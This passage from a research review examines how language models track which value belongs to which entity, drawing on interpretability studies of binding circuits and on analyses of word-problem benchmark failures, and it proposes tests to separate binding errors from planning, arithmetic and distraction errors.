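The model binds an added object to its box much as it binds objects in a static list. For "Put the watch into Box 1", it follows the same four steps that Prakash and colleagues found for static lists, each carried out by a group of attention heads. The heads in the early steps are mostly different, but they pass on the object's place along the same directions in activation space. Tang and colleagues identified these directions from the initial descriptions, and patching only those directions worked equally well for the added objects.

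Removing an object is different because the model has to avoid an answer instead of finding one. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes at both the word "jar" and the box label could detect that the jar was gone. Erasing this information at the box label didn't change the answer, but erasing it at "jar" in the early layers made the model name the jar again. The tag that affects the answer therefore marks the jar as removed from every box, not just Box 2. This shortcut never fails in the original dataset, where each object is in only one box.

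It should fail when two owners have the same kind of item. If Ana and Ben each have a kite and Ana loses hers, the tag on "kite" could also suppress Ben's. Tang and colleagues tested this prediction and two others, with 300 texts for each:

| Situation | Object wrongly missing, CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly missing, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
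| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

In the test with two pills, erasing the tag at the best layer brought the missing pill back in 73% of the smaller model's failures and 74% of the larger model's, so the tag seems to cause most of these errors. The 1% for the returned peach shows that Llama-3.1-70B can take the order of events into account, so it can't be relying on a blanket tag alone. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle removal differently.

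### Redirecting the search after a swap

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a single swap. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The items in R and S are then swapped, and the model is asked what Box R contains. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

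The model might rewrite both bindings as soon as it reads the swap. Oh and Demberg propose instead that it keeps the original bindings and changes only which tag it searches for. If the swap involves the boxes with tags *i* and *j*, the search follows

ρ(*i*) = *j*, ρ(*j*) = *i*, and ρ(*k*) = *k* for every other box.

Five groups of attention heads carry this out:

1. The first group records the identity of a box where the list mentions it.
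2. The second carries this information along the swap sentence.
3. The third uses it to attend to the box whose tag the search now needs.
4. The fourth brings that tag to the end of the prompt, where it acts as a pointer.
5. The last group follows the pointer to "sock" in the original list and raises its score.

In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. None of the 38 belonged to the first group, possibly because the vectors already contained that group's information.

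To test the fourth group of heads, the researchers copied its attention pattern from a second text into the original. When the second text listed the boxes in a different order, with the answer first, this raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original, by 6.79. When the second text differed only in its objects, copying the pattern raised the score of that text's answer by just 0.26. So these heads select a position to read from and don't carry the object itself.

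Patching also suggests that the model applies the swap late. Changing the vector at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect than changing it at the end of the swap sentence, and worked for questions about all three boxes. Tang and colleagues likewise found that models combine the information only when they reach the question.

The evidence for matching tags is strongest in Gemma 2 9B. Shifting the tag in the fourth group's query vectors moved the focus of attention to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift. Shifting the keys as well mostly cancelled the effect. In the Llama models, the keys mattered much more than the queries, and in Gemma 3 12B, the query shift moved the focus less often than a random shift did.

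### Long chains of changes

Recent commercial models still make mistakes when many changes depend on one another. Guo and colleagues wrote 40 logs of 2,048 operations on 16 slots, each holding one parcel or build file. Many operations rotate the contents of two to four slots, while others have no effect because they are cancelled or are only tests. GPT-5.6 Sol named the right item in a slot for 9 of the 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 for 18, though nine of the Opus runs reached the output limit. Both models were right all 40 times when the prompt gave the final contents.

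All 13 wrong answers from Opus named an earlier occupant of the slot, but this is weak evidence of interference because the same 16 items move so often that each slot has probably held all of them. In one failure, Opus traced an item back correctly through 210 moves and then misread the next one. At that rate, tracing an item through a full log takes about 280 moves. If errors are independent and never cancel, getting 58% of completed answers right requires 99.8% accuracy on each move.

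Irrelevant operations seem to make the task harder for Sol. It failed on all four trial logs but solved all four when the researchers cancelled the operations that didn't affect the answer. A larger follow-up ended early, after 18 answers, all correct.

### Moving objects is not arithmetic

When characters swap objects, such as a sock, the model only has to redirect its search to a different word already in the text. Changed amounts also require arithmetic. If Ben has 25 and gives 5 to Cal, who has 47, Ben's new total of 20 doesn't appear in the text. The model has to retrieve 25 and 5, recognize that Ben is the giver, and subtract. It then has to add the same 5 to Cal's 47.

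The removal tag doesn't transfer easily to changing amounts either. Ben still has apples after the gift, so suppressing "apples" would be wrong for him and for everyone else. Suppressing "25" could disrupt the tracking of another person who has 25, and it wouldn't produce 20. Tang and colleagues worked with objects, not amounts, and Oh and Demberg leave adding, removing and repeated swaps to future work.

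The closest test with numbers again uses overwriting. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) showed three models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters up to 96 successive values of a temperature, stock price or page count. As the number of values grew, average accuracy on the latest one fell from nearly 100% to between 65% and 70%, though Qwen2.5-7B stayed above 90% over most of the range. This suggests that old numbers can interfere with new ones, but each update stated the new number directly, as if a story said "Ben now has 20".

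A model that writes out its working can turn a gift into this easier task. Once it has written "Ben: 25 − 5 = 20", later steps can look up the 20, and the 25 becomes an old value like those in these tests. A short story leaves only one or two old values per person. In tests with words instead of numbers, Qwen2.5-7B was still at least 96% accurate after 32 successive values, so it should rarely use a single old amount by mistake once it has written the new one.

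## Whether binding errors explain failures on word-problem benchmarks

Models can mix up which value in a list belongs to which entity, but they may get school word problems wrong for other reasons. The hypothesis to test is that some wrong answers occur because the model retrieves the wrong value, even though it chose the right operation and could do the arithmetic.

Suppose the apple problem gains a fifth person. Ana has 31 apples, Ben has 25, Cal has 47, Dee has 18 and Eve has 14. The question is still how many more apples Cal has than Ben, and the answer is still 22. A model that answers 33 may have used Eve's amount for Ben's (47 − 14), which is a binding error. A model that answers 8 may have matched Cal and Ben to the right amounts but also subtracted Eve's (47 − 25 − 14), which is a failure to ignore irrelevant information rather than a binding error.

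### Five explanations for a wrong answer

The best evidence for binding errors comes from tests with few other possible sources of error. Models return other entities' values even when a question requires only one value and no arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues also found solutions to computer-generated school problems in which a small model read the wrong quantity but then calculated correctly with it.

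Other explanations also have support. When Cheng and colleagues made Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models answer directly, calculation limited them more than setting up the problem did. Many benchmark problems are public, so a model may have memorised them in training and do worse when the details change. Models also have more chances to choose a wrong plan in problems with many steps, and they often use irrelevant numbers.

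For the apple problem, the five explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What should lower accuracy | What should repair the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binding error | More people with apples, but the same subtraction | Restating Ben's and Cal's amounts |
| Wrong plan | A more confusing way to ask for the difference | Stating the operation |
| Arithmetic slip | Larger amounts | A calculator |
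| Memorised problem | New names or amounts in a published problem | Restoring the published version |
| Distraction | A number that looks useful but isn't | Deleting that number |

Most benchmarks change several of these things at once, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

### New names and new numbers

Models may have memorised public collections such as GSM8K. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. The 25 models tested saw eight solved examples, then wrote out their working.

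Separate tests changed only the names (of people, foods, places and currencies) or only the numbers. Accuracy was lower and varied more from one set of versions to another when the numbers changed than when the names did. When only the names changed, accuracy stayed closer to the score on the original problems.

Changing the names in these tests didn't make binding any harder, so the small effect of names doesn't count against binding errors as a cause of failure. The templates used common names and kept the same number of people in the same order. If a model finds Ben's amount by matching his name, it should find Omar's just as easily. Changing the numbers had a larger effect, but that isn't evidence for binding errors, because new amounts change the arithmetic.

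The drop from the original problems to the new versions is also less certain than it first appeared. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models. It gave each template its own baseline difficulty and estimated how much the new versions changed the odds of a correct answer. The change was statistically significant in only eight models.

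They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers. To measure this, they added up the logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a problem:

γ = Σ log₁₀ *n*

The four amounts in the original apple problem give a γ of 5.8, and adding a zero to the end of each would raise it to 9.8. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for γ, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

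Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their reading by arguing that a system that truly understood a question would answer every version of it the same way, so the variation itself is a sign of weakness. But they accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the solved examples to look for causes. One format only reworded the solutions. Another added the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution", and listed the relevant amounts under "Given". In two more formats, the model wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation.

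The models responded differently:

- In gemma-2b, the drop remained after rewording but disappeared when the solutions listed the amounts. Długosz and colleagues suggest that this model binds values to objects unreliably and that the list helps. (This is an older model than the gemma-2-2b-it of the patching experiments.)
- In phi-2, the drop remained in both written formats and disappeared in both program formats, which suggests trouble with arithmetic.
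- In gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the drop appeared only with the original format, and the size of the numbers explained little of it. Długosz and colleagues attribute it to patterns learned from the training data.

Only the result for gemma-2b suggests binding errors, and it is weak evidence. A drop that is significant in one format but not in another may be nearly the same size in both. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that this model solved only 11% of the original problems and 8.2% of the new versions, so the drop involves very few answers. The format also restates the goal, which could correct a wrong plan. Długosz and colleagues call their explanations hypotheses and say that confirming them would require methods such as patching.

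### Longer problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems longer. In one template, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is $31. The next version adds a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the total to $24. The longest version also takes 25% off any bill above $10, which lowers it to $18.

The table gives each model's accuracy on the original problems, the ordinary new versions, and versions with one or two extra clauses. The last column shows accuracy on versions with an irrelevant clause.

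| Model | Original | New version | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Extra clauses sharply lowered the smaller models' accuracy. The clauses add values to keep apart, as a test of binding should, but they also add steps. In the phone problem, the model has to split the call into three periods and then decide whether the discount applies, so it could remember every rate and still get the wrong answer.

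Arithmetic slips probably explain only a small part of this decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 97.1% of the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions were correct in the versions with two extra clauses. If slips were independent, a solution with eight equations would be free of them 79% of the time. Solutions would need about 30 equations each for slips alone to reduce accuracy to 42%.

Checking a model's arithmetic can't distinguish binding errors from wrong plans, because the arithmetic can be correct in both cases. A model might use Dee's amount instead of Ben's and correctly compute "47 − 18 = 29", or it might correctly add two amounts when it should have subtracted them.

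### Irrelevant clauses

The last column of the table shows results on GSM-NoOp, whose problems each include a statement that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

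Both models wrote the correct number for each day and matched the small kiwis to the right day. Their mistake was subtracting the five small kiwis, which isn't a binding error.

In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291. o1-preview copied all three prices correctly but then reduced each by 10% and answered $261.90. This differs from using an outdated amount in a story whose amounts change, because the text never gave last year's prices and the model had to calculate them.

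These examples are hand-picked, so other GSM-NoOp failures could involve binding. Their irrelevant clauses also describe items already in the problem. A better test of binding would introduce someone like Eve, who has her own number of apples, and count how often the model uses that number instead of Ben's.

Mirzadeh and colleagues showed the models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. Some models improved a great deal and others hardly at all. The solved versions show which operations the problem needs, so they should have corrected many wrong plans. The mixed result suggests that the models failed for different reasons.

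These scores are outdated. The newest model they cover is o1-preview, from 2024, and a literature search found no GSM-Symbolic or GSM-NoOp scores for current models. Current models make few errors on ordinary GSM8K problems, so there are few failures to explain. In Zhang and colleagues' long-text tests, eight recent models solved between 90% and 100% of the problems placed at the end of the text.

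### Studies that sort errors by cause

Researchers have sorted wrong answers by cause in several recent studies, but they rarely have a separate category for errors in which the model used another entity's value. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 230 errors of logic, 185 of understanding, 135 of arithmetic or algebra, and 32 of mathematical knowledge, with some problems counted in more than one category.

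The 185 errors of understanding include 69 misread figures or tables, 53 ignored conditions, 31 invented conditions, 27 misinterpreted conditions, and 5 mistakes about ranges, quantities or comparisons. Using Dee's number of apples where Ben's is needed doesn't clearly belong in any of these groups. It might also count as an error of logic, so we can't tell from the totals how common binding errors are.

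*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) classes copying mistakes, such as writing 1,337,042 as 13,337,042, and arithmetic slips as "non-logical" errors, and all other errors as "logical". A binding error, such as copying Dee's 18 accurately but using it for Ben, would probably count as logical, along with missing steps and wrong operations.

Broad categories also make labels unreliable. In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified errors on 1,000 questions from three collections, but their labels were inconsistent because the categories were vaguely defined. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), o4-mini checked whether a model had miscopied probabilities from the problem. A researcher who reviewed 30 of its judgments agreed with 25. If binding errors are rare, a judge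 that is wrong one time in six could easily report more false errors than real ones.

Even an error explicitly labelled a "binding" failure may not be one. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "entity-attribute binding failure" for a case in which a buyer could afford "5 more articles" and the model took this to mean 6 articles in total. The model misread a comparison rather than using a value that belonged to someone else. The label "working memory" is broader still. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses it for failures when a task exceeds what a model can hold and manipulate, which could include lost bindings, outdated values and forgotten steps.

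### Right plan, wrong numbers

Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026) made the clearest attempt to separate planning from the use of the right numbers. In *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, they asked models to turn descriptions of business optimisation problems into programs. In one example, each batch of a catalyst earns 7.12, needs 1.85 hours in a reactor and takes 5.99 hours to package. The model has to write a program that finds the most profitable mix of products within the available hours. Specialised software then does the arithmetic, so wrong answers can't come from the model's own calculations.

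Gao and colleagues define binding more broadly than most research on lists does. They use the term to mean putting every number from the description in its correct place in the program. A model fails if it uses the packaging time for the reactor, which is close to a binding error in the narrower sense, but it also fails if it writes 5.89 instead of 5.99.

Qwen2.5 models of different sizes were tested on 1,012 of these problems. Almost all the failures of the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, came from a wrong plan. At 32 billion parameters, 86% of failures came from wrong numbers in a program with the right structure. As models improve at planning, number errors may therefore make up more of the remaining failures, even if these errors don't become more common.

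The classification isn't perfect. In a related analysis, between 60.4% and 92.3% of capable models' failures had the right number of variables and constraints but the wrong result. A program with one reversed inequality would also fit that description, even if all its numbers were correct.

Gao and colleagues then increased the amount of data without changing the form of the problem, using 50 small and 50 large problems of each type:

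| Type of problem | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 1,400 → 23,000 | 100% → 90% | 100% → 32% |
| Transport with two goals | 3,600 → 35,000 | 70% → 48% | 60% → 0% |
| Queues and staffing | 5,400 → 34,000 | 80% → 66% | 56% → 0% |

The transport problems are the most informative. Both models solved every small one, so they could plan this type of problem. The plan stays the same when there are more suppliers and customers. But the large problems are also much longer, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of values.

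Putting the correct numbers in a file that the program could read raised accuracy by 12 to 27 percentage points on the types of problem that depended most on data. On the problems written as prose, Qwen2.5-7B solved 13.3% by itself and 100% when it received the correct values in a structured form.

This is strong evidence that models can fail because they put numbers in the wrong places. But the structured data labels each number with its role, so the model also has less to work out from the text. A school problem with four people contains far fewer values than these tasks, so the rates shouldn't carry over.

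### How small lookup errors add up

A model that retrieves each value correctly 98% of the time may sound reliable, but many problems need several values. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that the model retrieves value *j* correctly, and *m* the number of values it needs. Ravulapalli and Chadha give limits on the probability that all of them are right:

max{0, 1 − Σ(1 − *p*ⱼ)} ≤ P(all *m* correct) ≤ min *p*ⱼ

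The probability that the model gets all the values right is at least one minus the sum of their error probabilities, and at most the probability that it gets the hardest one right. Neither limit assumes that the errors are independent.

If a model gets each of five values right with probability 0.98, the probability that it gets all five right is between 0.90 and 0.98. It is 0.90 if the model never makes more than one error per problem, and 0.98 if each problem has either five errors or none. If errors are independent, it is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904.

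| Values needed | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.817 | 0.980 |
| 20 | 0.600 | 0.668 | 0.980 |

The load is different from the number of values needed to answer the question. The original apple problem has a load of four, but answering the question takes only two amounts. Adding Eve raises the load to five, and the answer still depends on two amounts. If adding her makes errors more common, it does so by making each lookup less reliable.

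A high average accuracy can also hide lower accuracy on one value. Suppose a model always retrieves four of the five values but retrieves the middle one only 90% of the time. Its average accuracy is 98%, but it gets all five right in only 90% of problems. If each lookup succeeds 99.8% of the time, the model will get all five right at least 99% of the time, whatever the pattern of errors.

We can also use a benchmark score to estimate the maximum rate of lookup errors. GPT-4o solved 95% of the original problems in GSM-Symbolic. If every problem required looking up five values, lookup errors were independent, and each error made the answer wrong, at most about 1% of lookups could have failed. The true rate would be lower if arithmetic or planning caused some of the wrong answers, and could be higher if some lookup errors left the answer unchanged.

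Gao and colleagues argue that errors also multiply this way in retrieval tests. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy at retrieving a single value fell gradually, from 96% in texts of 1,000 tokens to 63% in texts of 32,000. When a question asked for several values and all had to be right, accuracy fell from above 90% to 0% between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Multiplication explains why accuracy fell further with several values, but may not explain the full difference. Even at 63% accuracy per value, a question would need a dozen independent lookups to bring overall accuracy below 0.5%. Unless the questions asked for that many values, retrieving several at once probably also made each lookup less reliable.

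### What would identify a binding error

One wrong answer is rarely enough to identify a binding error. Four kinds of evidence together would make a good case for one, but any of them can mislead on its own.

If a binding error caused a wrong answer, that answer should match a calculation that uses another owner's value, as 29 does in the original apple problem. But some answers will match by chance. Four people give six possible differences, five of which are wrong answers to this question. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the other whole numbers from 1 to 99, about 5% would match one of those five. With ten people there are 45 differences, so chance matches could be much more common. A match also can't show whether the model retrieved the wrong amount or misidentified the person in the question. And this test misses binding errors when the amounts are equal, because the answer doesn't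 change, or close, because the error looks like an arithmetic slip.

If binding errors explain the failures, accuracy should change with the number of people, their order or the similarity of their names, even when the arithmetic stays at 47 − 25. Researchers could add people with apples, move Ben to the middle of the list, or rename Dee "Benn". But each new person also makes the text longer and adds a number that might distract the model. To control for length, researchers could instead add sentences of the same length without amounts. To check for distraction, they could look at the model's working to see whether an extra amount replaced Ben's or was included as an additional term. This test would miss a model that makes binding errors at the same rate in every version.

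If a binding error caused the wrong answer, restating the right amount just before the question ("Ben has 25 apples") should correct it. *Legible Failures* found that a similar reminder, which restated the binding a probe had read, raised accuracy on simple lists. In a word problem, however, the reminder also hints that Ben's amount matters, and that hint could correct a wrong plan. One control would be to restate Dee's amount instead. Another would be to tell the model to subtract Ben's amount from Cal's without giving either number. Even if the reminder doesn't help, the answer may still contain a binding error along with an arithmetic mistake.

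Finally, evidence from probes and patching should agree. Probes have found that models represented the correct bindings for some list questions they answered incorrectly, but nobody has shown how often this happens on word problems.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran patching experiments on GSM8K itself in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They added typing errors to the problems, then restored parts of the model's processing from a run on the clean text. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the vectors that represent the original tokens recovered about 56% of the lost accuracy. Restoring the attention pattern as well recovered 71%, while restoring attention alone made the model worse. These percentages are rough because each comparison used only 100 problems.

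Their experiment tested damaged text, not binding, but a similar one could patch only the link between Ben and his amount. This experiment would miss redundant copies of that link elsewhere in the model. A successful patch would show only that a damaged link can cause an error, so researchers would also need to check whether the same damage occurs when the model makes errors on its own. Outside researchers have to rely on the other three kinds of evidence for closed commercial models.

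No published study seems to have combined all four on the same word-problem errors. Gao and colleagues come closest, with a fixed plan, more data and a successful repair, but they don't show that the wrong numbers belonged to other entities.

### Do written steps help?

Writing out the steps could make binding easier. Once a model has written "Cal has 47 and Ben has 25", the two amounts are close to the subtraction, with no one else's amount between them. But the model first has to find those amounts in the original list. If it wrongly writes "Ben has 18", the later steps will probably repeat the error. Written steps therefore help only if the model copies amounts more reliably than it retrieves them during a calculation, or if it later corrects its mistakes.

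Testing how written steps help would require giving the same model the same problems with and without them, and scoring its lookups separately from its arithmetic. GSM-Symbolic doesn't allow this comparison because all its scores come from written solutions. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that much of the benefit on GSM8K comes from better calculation, since calculation was the main limit when models answered directly. There is also some evidence of a benefit for retrieval. In the multilingual tests with 20 documents, extended reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of the relevant document's position.

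Gao and colleagues found little benefit from extended reasoning on their optimisation problems. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 80.6% on the problems written as prose, compared with 79.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. On the problems with tables, the scores were 72.9% and 72.0%. Prompts that encouraged step-by-step reasoning didn't help either. But these are two different models, and both had to write the amounts into a program, so neither answered entirely without written steps.

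The format that lists the given amounts seemed to help gemma-2b, but Długosz and colleagues report that both this format and the other reworded one greatly reduced the accuracy of Meta-Llama-3-8B, which often gave no answer. They suggest that the model struggled to follow an unfamiliar format while solving the problem.

Typing errors also reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more with reasoning turned on than with it off. Zhu and colleagues tested the model on four benchmarks, including GSM8K, with one neighbouring-key typo in 10% of the words. Average accuracy fell by 14.7 percentage points with reasoning and 9.3 points without it, from almost the same starting level. Damaged numbers contributed most to the GSM8K failures. The result shows that a model can write out its steps and still work from the wrong number, although a mistyped amount isn't a binding error.

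Written steps can even make confusion more likely, because each intermediate result is another value to keep apart. *FlashMem* (2026) describes a party-planning problem that calls for gift bags for each invited guest. The model correctly calculated how many guests would attend, but then used that number for the gift bags instead of the number invited. Changing the model's internal memory after that calculation, to remind it of the original condition, corrected the answer. This is only one example, but it looks much more like a binding error than the GSM-NoOp examples do, because the plan was sound and the model used a number that belonged to a different group.

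A direct test could use the list with Eve in it and ask each model for the same subtraction under four conditions. Each model would answer immediately, after copying Ben's and Cal's amounts, after writing an equally long passage without any amounts, or from a prompt that already repeats the right amounts. If copying helps more than writing the unrelated passage, the benefit comes from the restated amounts and not just the extra text. The gap in accuracy between copying the amounts and receiving them would show how many errors the model makes while copying.
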